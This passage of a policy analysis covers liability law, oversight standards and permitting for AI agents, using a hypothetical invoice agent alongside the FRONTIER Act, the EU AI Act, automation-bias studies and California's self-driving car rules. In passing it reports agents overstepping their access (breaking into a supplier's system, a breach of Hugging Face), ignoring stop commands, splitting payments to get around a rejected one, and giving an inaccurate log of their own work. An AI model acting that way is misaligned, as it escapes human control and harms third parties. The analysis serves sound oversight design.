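In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to check that they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

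The bill defines that level as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is less demanding than the Hand formula. Suppose a model has $100 billion of expected benefits and $40 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and the developer could halve the harm by spending $1 billion. The model would pass the bill's test without that spending, but a court applying the Hand formula would find the developer negligent for not spending $1 billion to prevent $20 billion of expected harm.

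Ordinary lawsuits would probably survive the bill. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but it preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. If states could no longer enforce those statutes, victims would also find it harder to cite violations as evidence. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so it has little time left before the current Congress ends.

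The EU's AI Act leaves the technical detail to European standards organizations. Once the European Commission has approved and listed their standards, regulators presume that a company that follows them has a system that meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. This presumption doesn't protect the company from a claim for damages.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the standards companies would follow were not finished. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the accounting firm would have to look elsewhere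 for guidance.

| Law or proposal | Main demand on developers | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and reports | No immunity | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | No immunity | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Leaves existing claims in place | Mostly takes effect in January 2027 |
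| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a test report | Immunity for catastrophes unless intentional or reckless | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| RISE Act | Publish information about the model | Immunity for errors in professional use | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Great American AI Act | Framework with two audits a year | Overrides some state laws on AI development | Discussion draft |
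| FRONTIER Act | Framework, audits, and verifiers for the largest | Preserves generally applicable law | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| EU AI Act standards | Optional way to show compliance | No immunity | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |

### Aguirre's safe harbors

Aguirre's plan also rewards compliance with lower liability. A company that qualifies for a safe harbor would move from strict, joint and several liability back to the ordinary fault-based rule, which is much less protection than immunity. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define the three properties that together trigger strict liability.

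A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. It has strong intelligence, which Aguirre also calls capability, if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A company can leave this regime by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, and so lacks one of the properties. It can also show that the system is safe and controllable, through either a mathematical proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm. To make any of these claims, it must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to a government agency or an auditor accredited by the agency. Developers of small models only need to give credible estimates of the computing power they used.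 The limit for small models would be at most 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, a tenth of the level at which Aguirre would ban training.

A self-driving car is autonomous and may drive as well as an expert, but it is narrow, so Aguirre would keep it under existing vehicle regulation and ordinary liability. An injured pedestrian would still have to prove negligence or a defect. His three properties don't measure how much total harm a system could cause. A faulty update could make thousands of cars crash on the same day. The appendixes also list financial trading bots as strongly autonomous, and a narrow one could qualify for a safe harbor and still disrupt a market. Aguirre leaves such dangers to other rules.

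A medical system that answers doctors' questions in every specialty is general and capable. It can't order drugs or tests, but the definition requires a passive system to remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". The developer would fail this test if a hospital could turn the system into an agent by connecting it to the software that orders prescriptions. The developer would have a better case if it sold only a locked application and kept customers from building on the model.

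The invoice agent does worse. It acts on its own and runs on a general model that we can assume is as good as a human bookkeeper. An agent that finds a password and deletes records in another company's system has gone beyond a fixed set of tasks, so it isn't narrow, even if the accounting firm says it only pays invoices. Requiring human approval for risky payments wouldn't make it passive, because it takes many steps between approvals. A 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss is also not negligible.

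The firm could instead deploy the narrower agent from the earlier example, which has no access to email or stored passwords. Under strict liability, it would cost the firm $200,000 a year in lost sales and $750,000 in expected damages. If the safe harbor applied and a court found the firm careful, the firm would lose only the $200,000. That would give it a much stronger reason to choose the narrower agent, but the people harmed would bear the $750,000 themselves.

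An agency might still reject the claim, because the appendixes describe a narrow system as one with limited tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for", and the model inside the agent can do far more. A standard would have to settle whether software restrictions around a general model are enough. Aguirre says strict liability can start before detailed standards exist, but his safe harbors can't work well until somebody has defined these terms and accredited the auditors. Until then, a careful company might be unable to prove that it qualifies for one.

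### A sample standard for the invoice agent

A useful standard would specify what the accounting firm must do and let an inspector check that the firm has done it. The figures below are illustrative.

1. **Approval.** The agent can't send more than $10,000, or pay a bank account for the first time, until a named person has approved the payment. An inspector submits test invoices to see whether the system holds them.
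2. **Access.** The agent can use only the accounts and actions on a written list. Software outside the model blocks everything else, including logins with passwords the agent finds. An inspector leaves a working password in a test mailbox.
3. **Stopping.** A designated employee can halt all of the agent's activity within one minute, at any hour. An inspector orders a stop without warning and times it.
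4. **Records.** The firm keeps a log of every action, and of what each reviewer saw and decided, for five years. The agent can't alter it. An inspector compares 50 randomly chosen payments with the bank's records.
5. **Testing and correction.** The firm tests the agent with forged invoices and planted passwords before launch and after every change of model. If it learns of a new danger, it reports it within three days and removes the affected function until it has fixed the problem. An inspector repeats some of the tests and looks in the logs for dangers the firm didn't report.

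The access requirement would have protected the timber supplier, but the requirement that a human approve large payments would not have, because the agent damaged the supplier's records without sending any payment.

The testing and correction requirement also makes it safer to presume that a firm complying with the standard took care. A firm that ignored the password problem in its logs would no longer comply, so it could not use the standard in its defense.

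### How standards fail

Companies can meet the wording of a standard without improving safety. The accounting firm could meet the approval requirement with a clerk who accepts everything, and a developer can publish a framework too vague to break. Small penalties make this more tempting. Illinois can fine a large developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since a large developer is defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the first fine can't exceed 0.2% of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for a year could be fined up to $365 million.

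Industry can also capture a standard, by shaping the rules or by influencing the people who check compliance. Aguirre wants consortia of companies to develop the definitions for his safe harbors together with nonprofits and government agencies. The companies know the technology best, but they would also gain from a generous definition of "narrow". Illinois bans financial ties between developers and auditors and doesn't let payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor each year and may prefer one that was lenient last time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its license if the models it approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

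Lawmakers may weaken a standard before it takes effect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some types of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The Illinois amendment likewise counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they breached Hugging Face, so a developer might not have to report a similar breach in Illinois unless the model had also deceived the developer in a particularly dangerous way. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

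Finally, rules become outdated. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model in three years with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so covering an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power would take another act of Congress.

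## Defining supervised deployment and testing it

Supervised deployment requires set limits and people who can intervene in time. An inspector can check the limits fairly easily, but whether people can act in time depends on how quickly the harm happens. A supervisor has to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the damage becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent.

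Suppose an employee of the accounting firm is watching the invoice agent live when it starts deleting the timber supplier's billing records at five a second. An alert reaches her after 20 seconds, she needs 40 seconds to understand it, and the agent stops a minute later, which the sample standard allows. By then it has deleted 600 records. Two minutes would be plenty of time to stop payment on a forged invoice if the money doesn't leave the bank until the next morning.

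The supervisor also has to understand what she sees. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know the system well enough, see enough of what it does and have enough control over it.

### Five forms of supervision

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides watching the agents and reviewing their work, the developers set limits beforehand and planned tasks with the agents. A legal standard can require any of five forms of supervision.

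| Form | What it can prevent | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Any harmful action that the reviewer recognizes | Earlier steps that looked harmless have already done the damage |
| Approval of risky actions only | Harmful actions that the screening flags | The screening has let the action through |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Harm that builds up over minutes or hours | The damage takes seconds, or the stop command fails |
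| Review afterward | Repetition, and losses that the firm can still reverse | The first occurrence is permanent |
| Limits on what the system may touch | Anything outside the limits, at any speed | The harmful action is within the limits, or someone set them wrongly |

People often can't tell what they are approving, even though approval of each action sounds like the strictest form of supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, whatever code the script contains.

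If people approve only risky actions, someone has to define "risky". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The invoice agent could read invoices without approval, but a first payment to a new bank account would go to a reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for other routes when a person turns down a request. If a reviewer rejected a $12,000 payment, the agent might send two payments of $6,000, each below the sample standard's $10,000 threshold. The software should therefore add up payments to the same account.

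Live monitoring requires a stop command that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent began deleting a safety researcher's emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. Unlike a message asking the agent to stop, a switch that cuts off its access to the mailbox does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

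When people review an AI agent's actions only afterward, they often discover a commitment it has already made. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Requiring his approval for spending money would have delayed the agent by one night.

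Limits on access work even when no one is watching, and they leave people with fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running its coding agent in a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. But a sandbox protects outsiders only if the company configures it correctly, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face breach. An agent can also do more than it was asked to do while staying within its access limits. The invoice agent could pay the wrong supplier using only the accounts on its list, so the firm would still need someone to approve large payments.

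### How many reviewers the invoice agent needs

Suppose the accounting firm's agent takes 20,000 actions a day across all its clients, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all would take 167 hours, so the firm would need about 21 reviewers who each work eight hours without a break. If software picked out the riskiest 2%, reviewers would have 400 actions to check, which would take 3.3 hours.

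Screening makes supervision affordable, but the software can miss harmful actions that reviewers might have caught. If the software flags 90% of harmful actions and reviewers stop 70% of those, together they prevent 63% (0.9 × 0.7). The base example assumed that approval cuts the chance of the $50 million loss by 75%, from 4% to 1%. If the chance falls in proportion to the harmful actions prevented, a 63% cut lowers it only to 1.48%. Approval then prevents $1.26 million of expected harm a year instead of $1.5 million.

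This example still assumes that supervision costs $1 million a year. Most of this would pay for the screening software, reviewers on call at night and the cost of delayed payments, since the checking itself takes less than half of one person's day. Under strict liability, approval would save the firm money only if its payment share exceeded 0.79, compared with two thirds in the base example. Even perfect reviewers could not stop the 10% of harmful actions that the software misses, so to prevent 75% of all harmful actions again, reviewers would have to stop 83% of those they see.

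### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

The assumption that reviewers stop 70% may be optimistic, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a usable product would be, so the exact figures may not apply to hospitals.

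Training doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for accuracy and the others scored 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians.

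People also become less attentive when they monitor a system that usually works. The lawyer Htin gives the example of a 2021 airliner crash in Indonesia in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. An invoice reviewer has even less reason to expect trouble. If she checks 400 flagged actions a day and one harmful action appears each month, she approves about 8,000 harmless ones for every harmful one.

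Skills can fade as well. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that as industrial machines take over more work, their operators get less practice and become less able to step in when the machines fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this observation to AI agents. A clerk who no longer processes invoices herself may gradually forget what a suspicious one looks like.

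### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether even an imperfect reviewer can improve on the AI alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

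When people were better at the task than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task in the same experiment was classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

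Later evidence is consistent with this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates this kind of comparison automatically as new studies appear, now covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trail whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those with conventional resources scored 75% on diagnosis, those working with an AI 82% to 85%, and the AI alone 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the combined groups was not statistically significant.

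These studies support the earlier objection that a firm may save money and reduce errors by dismissing its reviewers as AI improves. But they mostly measure average performance, while a safety standard for agents aims to prevent rare and serious harm. A reviewer who delays some correct payments could still be worth employing if she stops a break-in. Researchers have recently begun to study with agents whether reviewers would do so.

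### People supervising AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and about 6% of the actions the task required. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. Most of them had told the agent to ask each time, then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. All three groups reported a high sense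 of control.

Yan's definition of overreach affects these figures because it includes phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly endangers anyone and which most participants allowed. Excluding that call, participants who had to approve every action blocked 68% of overreach, close to the 70% assumption, and those who saw only the ten referred actions blocked 60%. On the other hand, overreach was far more common than harmful actions would be at the accounting firm, and the session took about 11 minutes, which leaves little time for attention to fade.

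Errors in technical work seem harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect the basic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. After 79% of their failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

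Showing supervisors a clearer account of the agent's work may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a new display and a test of it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. In an earlier test, a participant had an agent order food and believed its log, which listed three items when the shopping cart contained two. An invoice reviewer should therefore see the supplier's order and the bank's record as well as the agent's own summary.

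Supervising an agent's plan may prevent more problematic actions than watching the agent act. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 participants. Agents attempted problematic actions less often when supervision centered on a plan, but participants did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible.

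The table applies these catch rates to the invoice agent, assuming as before that the software flags 90% of harmful actions and supervision costs $1 million.

| Share of flagged harmful actions that reviewers stop | Share of all harmful actions prevented | Expected harm prevented per year | Gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% (needed for the base example) | 75% | $1.50 million | $500,000 gain |
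| 70% (assumed above) | 63% | $1.26 million | $260,000 gain |
| 54% (Yan, risky actions only) | 49% | $0.97 million | $30,000 loss |
| 39% (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 35% | $0.71 million | $290,000 loss |

Supervision breaks even when reviewers stop about 56% of the harmful actions they see. Below that rate, even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes would save money by running the agent without reviewers. If supervision cost $500,000, every row would show a gain. Neither experiment involved professional invoice reviewers, so a regulator would need to measure the catch rate at firms before it required approval.

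### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets out human oversight duties in two articles. Article 14 applies mainly to the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 applies to deployers. The accounting firm's agent doesn't count as high-risk, but if it did, the firm would probably be both provider and deployer. Lawmakers elsewhere could copy the wording for agents like the firm's.

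The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must suit the system's dangers, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

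- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The safe state matters for agents. If a supervisor stopped the invoice agent after it removed a supplier's old bank details but before it entered the new ones, the next payment might fail. The agent would need to enter the new details or restore the old ones.

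When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
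- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative enough;
- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months;
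- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them;
- use the provider's information for any data protection assessment they have to make;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, and police need authorization to identify suspects from biometric data after the event. Deployers may organize their own staff and resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

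Neither article is in effect yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the postponement agreed in May became law on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules apply to a system already in use by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore introduce a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid both articles for as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

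The two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but they give no figures for how many errors she must catch, how fast she must respond or how many decisions she may face in an hour. The duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias is especially weak, because the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed its errors. A company could formally comply even if its reviewers caught very few errors.

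### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who can't prevent harm may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. For example, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

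Htin finds the same problem in public offices. Social workers face criticism for ignoring the data if they overrule an algorithm before a tragedy, and for any resulting discrimination if they follow it. He warns that regulators make a breach of duty almost inevitable when they require people to do a task that people can't do reliably.

Suppose the accounting firm gives one clerk 2,000 actions to approve in an eight-hour day, about 14 seconds for each, and she approves the one that damages the timber supplier's records. If a court finds her careless, the firm normally has to pay. But the firm could argue that she did as well as anyone could in 14 seconds. If the court agreed and considered only her conduct, it would find nobody negligent and the supplier would receive nothing, so the firm would be better protected if it gave her more work than she could properly check.

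Htin's remedy is to examine the reviewer's job. A deploying firm would be negligent if it used a person as a "warm body" with no real influence, or failed to train her for the system's failures. The supplier could then win by showing that the firm had allowed 14 seconds per decision. The firm would no longer benefit from having a reviewer in name only, so negligence would again give a careful firm an incentive to supervise.

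### Testing the supervision

The most direct way to test supervision is to plant errors. An inspector could regularly insert forged invoices, altered bank details and logins with found passwords into the agent's work, while software keeps them from taking effect. Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute, because they often feel confident when they miss something. The inspector must insert the errors before the screening software runs, so that the test covers the software as well as the reviewers.

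The test also needs enough planted errors. If a firm stopped 13 of 20 errors, its true stopping rate could plausibly lie between 43% and 82%, so the inspector could not tell whether it met a 75% target. If it stopped 63 of 100, the range would be about 53% to 72%, which is below the target. Planting five errors a day would provide 100 in 20 working days.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment an earlier visible failure made no difference. But the programmers' success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of the rise, but telling reviewers which planted errors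 they missed takes little effort.

Warnings about individual cases can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on three other models' ratings. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The accounting firm could mark flagged payments in the same way, though reviewers might check a payment less carefully if its light was wrongly green.

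Htin also suggests, as a precaution, having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *From Tool to Teammate* compared this order with the reverse and found no significant difference. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the precaution protects against bad advice.

A standard should set a maximum response time for emergencies, measured from the alert until the agent has stopped. It should not set one for approvals, where the agent can wait until the reviewer has finished. In the coding experiment, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so pressure to decide quickly would probably let more errors through.

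Workload limits keep a firm from adding agents without adding people. If each reviewer may check at most 200 actions a day, the accounting firm needs two reviewers for its 400 flagged actions. If it doubles its clients, it has to hire two more or make the agent wait. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue, and preserving their skills. Reviewers at the accounting firm could keep up their skills by processing some invoices without the agent each week.

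Reviewers need the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager, since asking causes delay. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises deployers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. An inspector can check how often reviewers have halted the agent and whether the firm penalized anyone for a false alarm.

Finally, the firm should not be allowed to shift its liability to the reviewer. A law could forbid it to recover damages from her unless she acted dishonestly. She would still have reason to be careful, because the firm could retrain or reassign her if she kept missing planted errors. The same protection should extend to customers. The accounting firm might save money by sending approval requests to the furniture maker's bookkeeper and then argue that the bookkeeper had agreed to whatever the agent did. If the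 request read only "Resolve invoice discrepancy?", the bookkeeper could not have known that the agent would log in to the timber supplier's system, and her approval should not reduce what the firm owes the supplier.

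## Granting permission in stages, as for self-driving cars

Liability alone lets the accounting firm decide when its agent is ready, even if the agent could cause harm that money can't repair or that the firm can't pay for. A permit system makes the firm show evidence that the agent is ready before deploying it. It can also limit how many people a hidden fault affects.

Waiting for permission delays the benefits of deployment. With human approval, the invoice agent in the earlier example is worth $0.7 million a year to society after subtracting the cost of reviewers and the remaining harm, so a six-month delay would lose $350,000. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $50 million loss by at least 0.7 percentage points. Regulators can reduce the cost of waiting by letting a company start small and expand as it gathers evidence, as California does with self-driving cars.

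### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must first test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy them commercially, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the rules for a driverless passenger car.

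| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing required first | Controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | Another 50,000 miles without one |
| Who can intervene | A trained driver in the driver's seat | Remote staff | Remote staff |
| Proof of funds | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, with separate approval from the state's utilities commission |
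| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No fixed end |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles of testing at each stage. A company can prove it has funds with insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance.

At every stage the company must also submit a safety case, which the DMV reviews and may consult outside experts about. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 subjects for the safety case to cover, including cybersecurity, maintenance and what the car does after a crash. A safety driver must be able to take control immediately. These drivers need three years with a valid license, no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years.

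Before driverless testing, the company reports its miles, collisions, hard braking and system failures. It must have remote staff who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and can immobilize a car. If emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet away.

For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that cars be unable to drive themselves outside the conditions the company has declared, such as certain roads or weather. The DMV must also be satisfied that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase, which gives the department a lot of discretion. Covington also reports that the Teamsters union has threatened to sue over the rules and that some state and federal policymakers want to overturn them.

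A deployment permit also covers some dangers that liability misses. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has no data showing that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. Product liability would not normally treat this missing information as a defect. California requires companies to keep their maps current and to update the driving system whenever needed for safety. Privately owned cars may not drive themselves until the owner has installed the available updates.

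### What the miles can prove

The 100,000 miles that California requires are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. If a company's cars drove n miles without killing anyone, it could be 95% confident that their death rate was below about 3/n per mile. To show with that confidence that they matched the human rate, it would need about 240 million miles without a death, or 2,400 times California's requirement.

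Test driving can still reveal a system that fails often. It also shows whether the company can train drivers, keep records and respond to problems. To judge the risk of rare disasters, the DMV depends on the safety case and on what it learns after deployment.

### Reports, restrictions and suspension

During testing, companies file monthly reports on miles driven, hard braking, and each time a safety driver took over because the system had failed. If a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, the company reports that too. It must also send the DMV its federal crash reports. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV.

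Instead of taking a permit away, the DMV can reduce the number of cars, limit where and when they drive, or require a person in the vehicle again. The last of these moves a company back from unsupervised to supervised driving.

The department normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can suspend either one immediately if there is an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also immediately suspend a deployment permit if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, but its cars must stay off the road in the meantime. It must explain how it has dealt with the problem before it can resume.

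### The Tempe crash

In December 2016 Uber started testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night.

Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, and the only one in this car, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted by her phone. The investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but they also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers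 poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The case is the standard example of the moral crumple zone.

A person in the driver's seat was not enough, because Uber had made her job harder and didn't check whether she was doing it. California's rules cover a safety driver's record and training in detail, but they don't expressly require a second employee or a camera that detects inattention. A regulator could require both, or could test drivers' reactions as an inspector would test the invoice reviewers. Uber's move to Arizona also shows how easily a company can avoid one state's permit rules. An AI company could move even more easily, since an agent running in one state can reach computers in all the others. A state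 would have to apply its permit to agents that serve its residents, wherever the company runs them.

### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already selling driverless rides when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had struck her first and thrown her into the car's path. The Cruise car stopped, then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

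The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate the matter later found that its staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection and had not told officials about the dragging.

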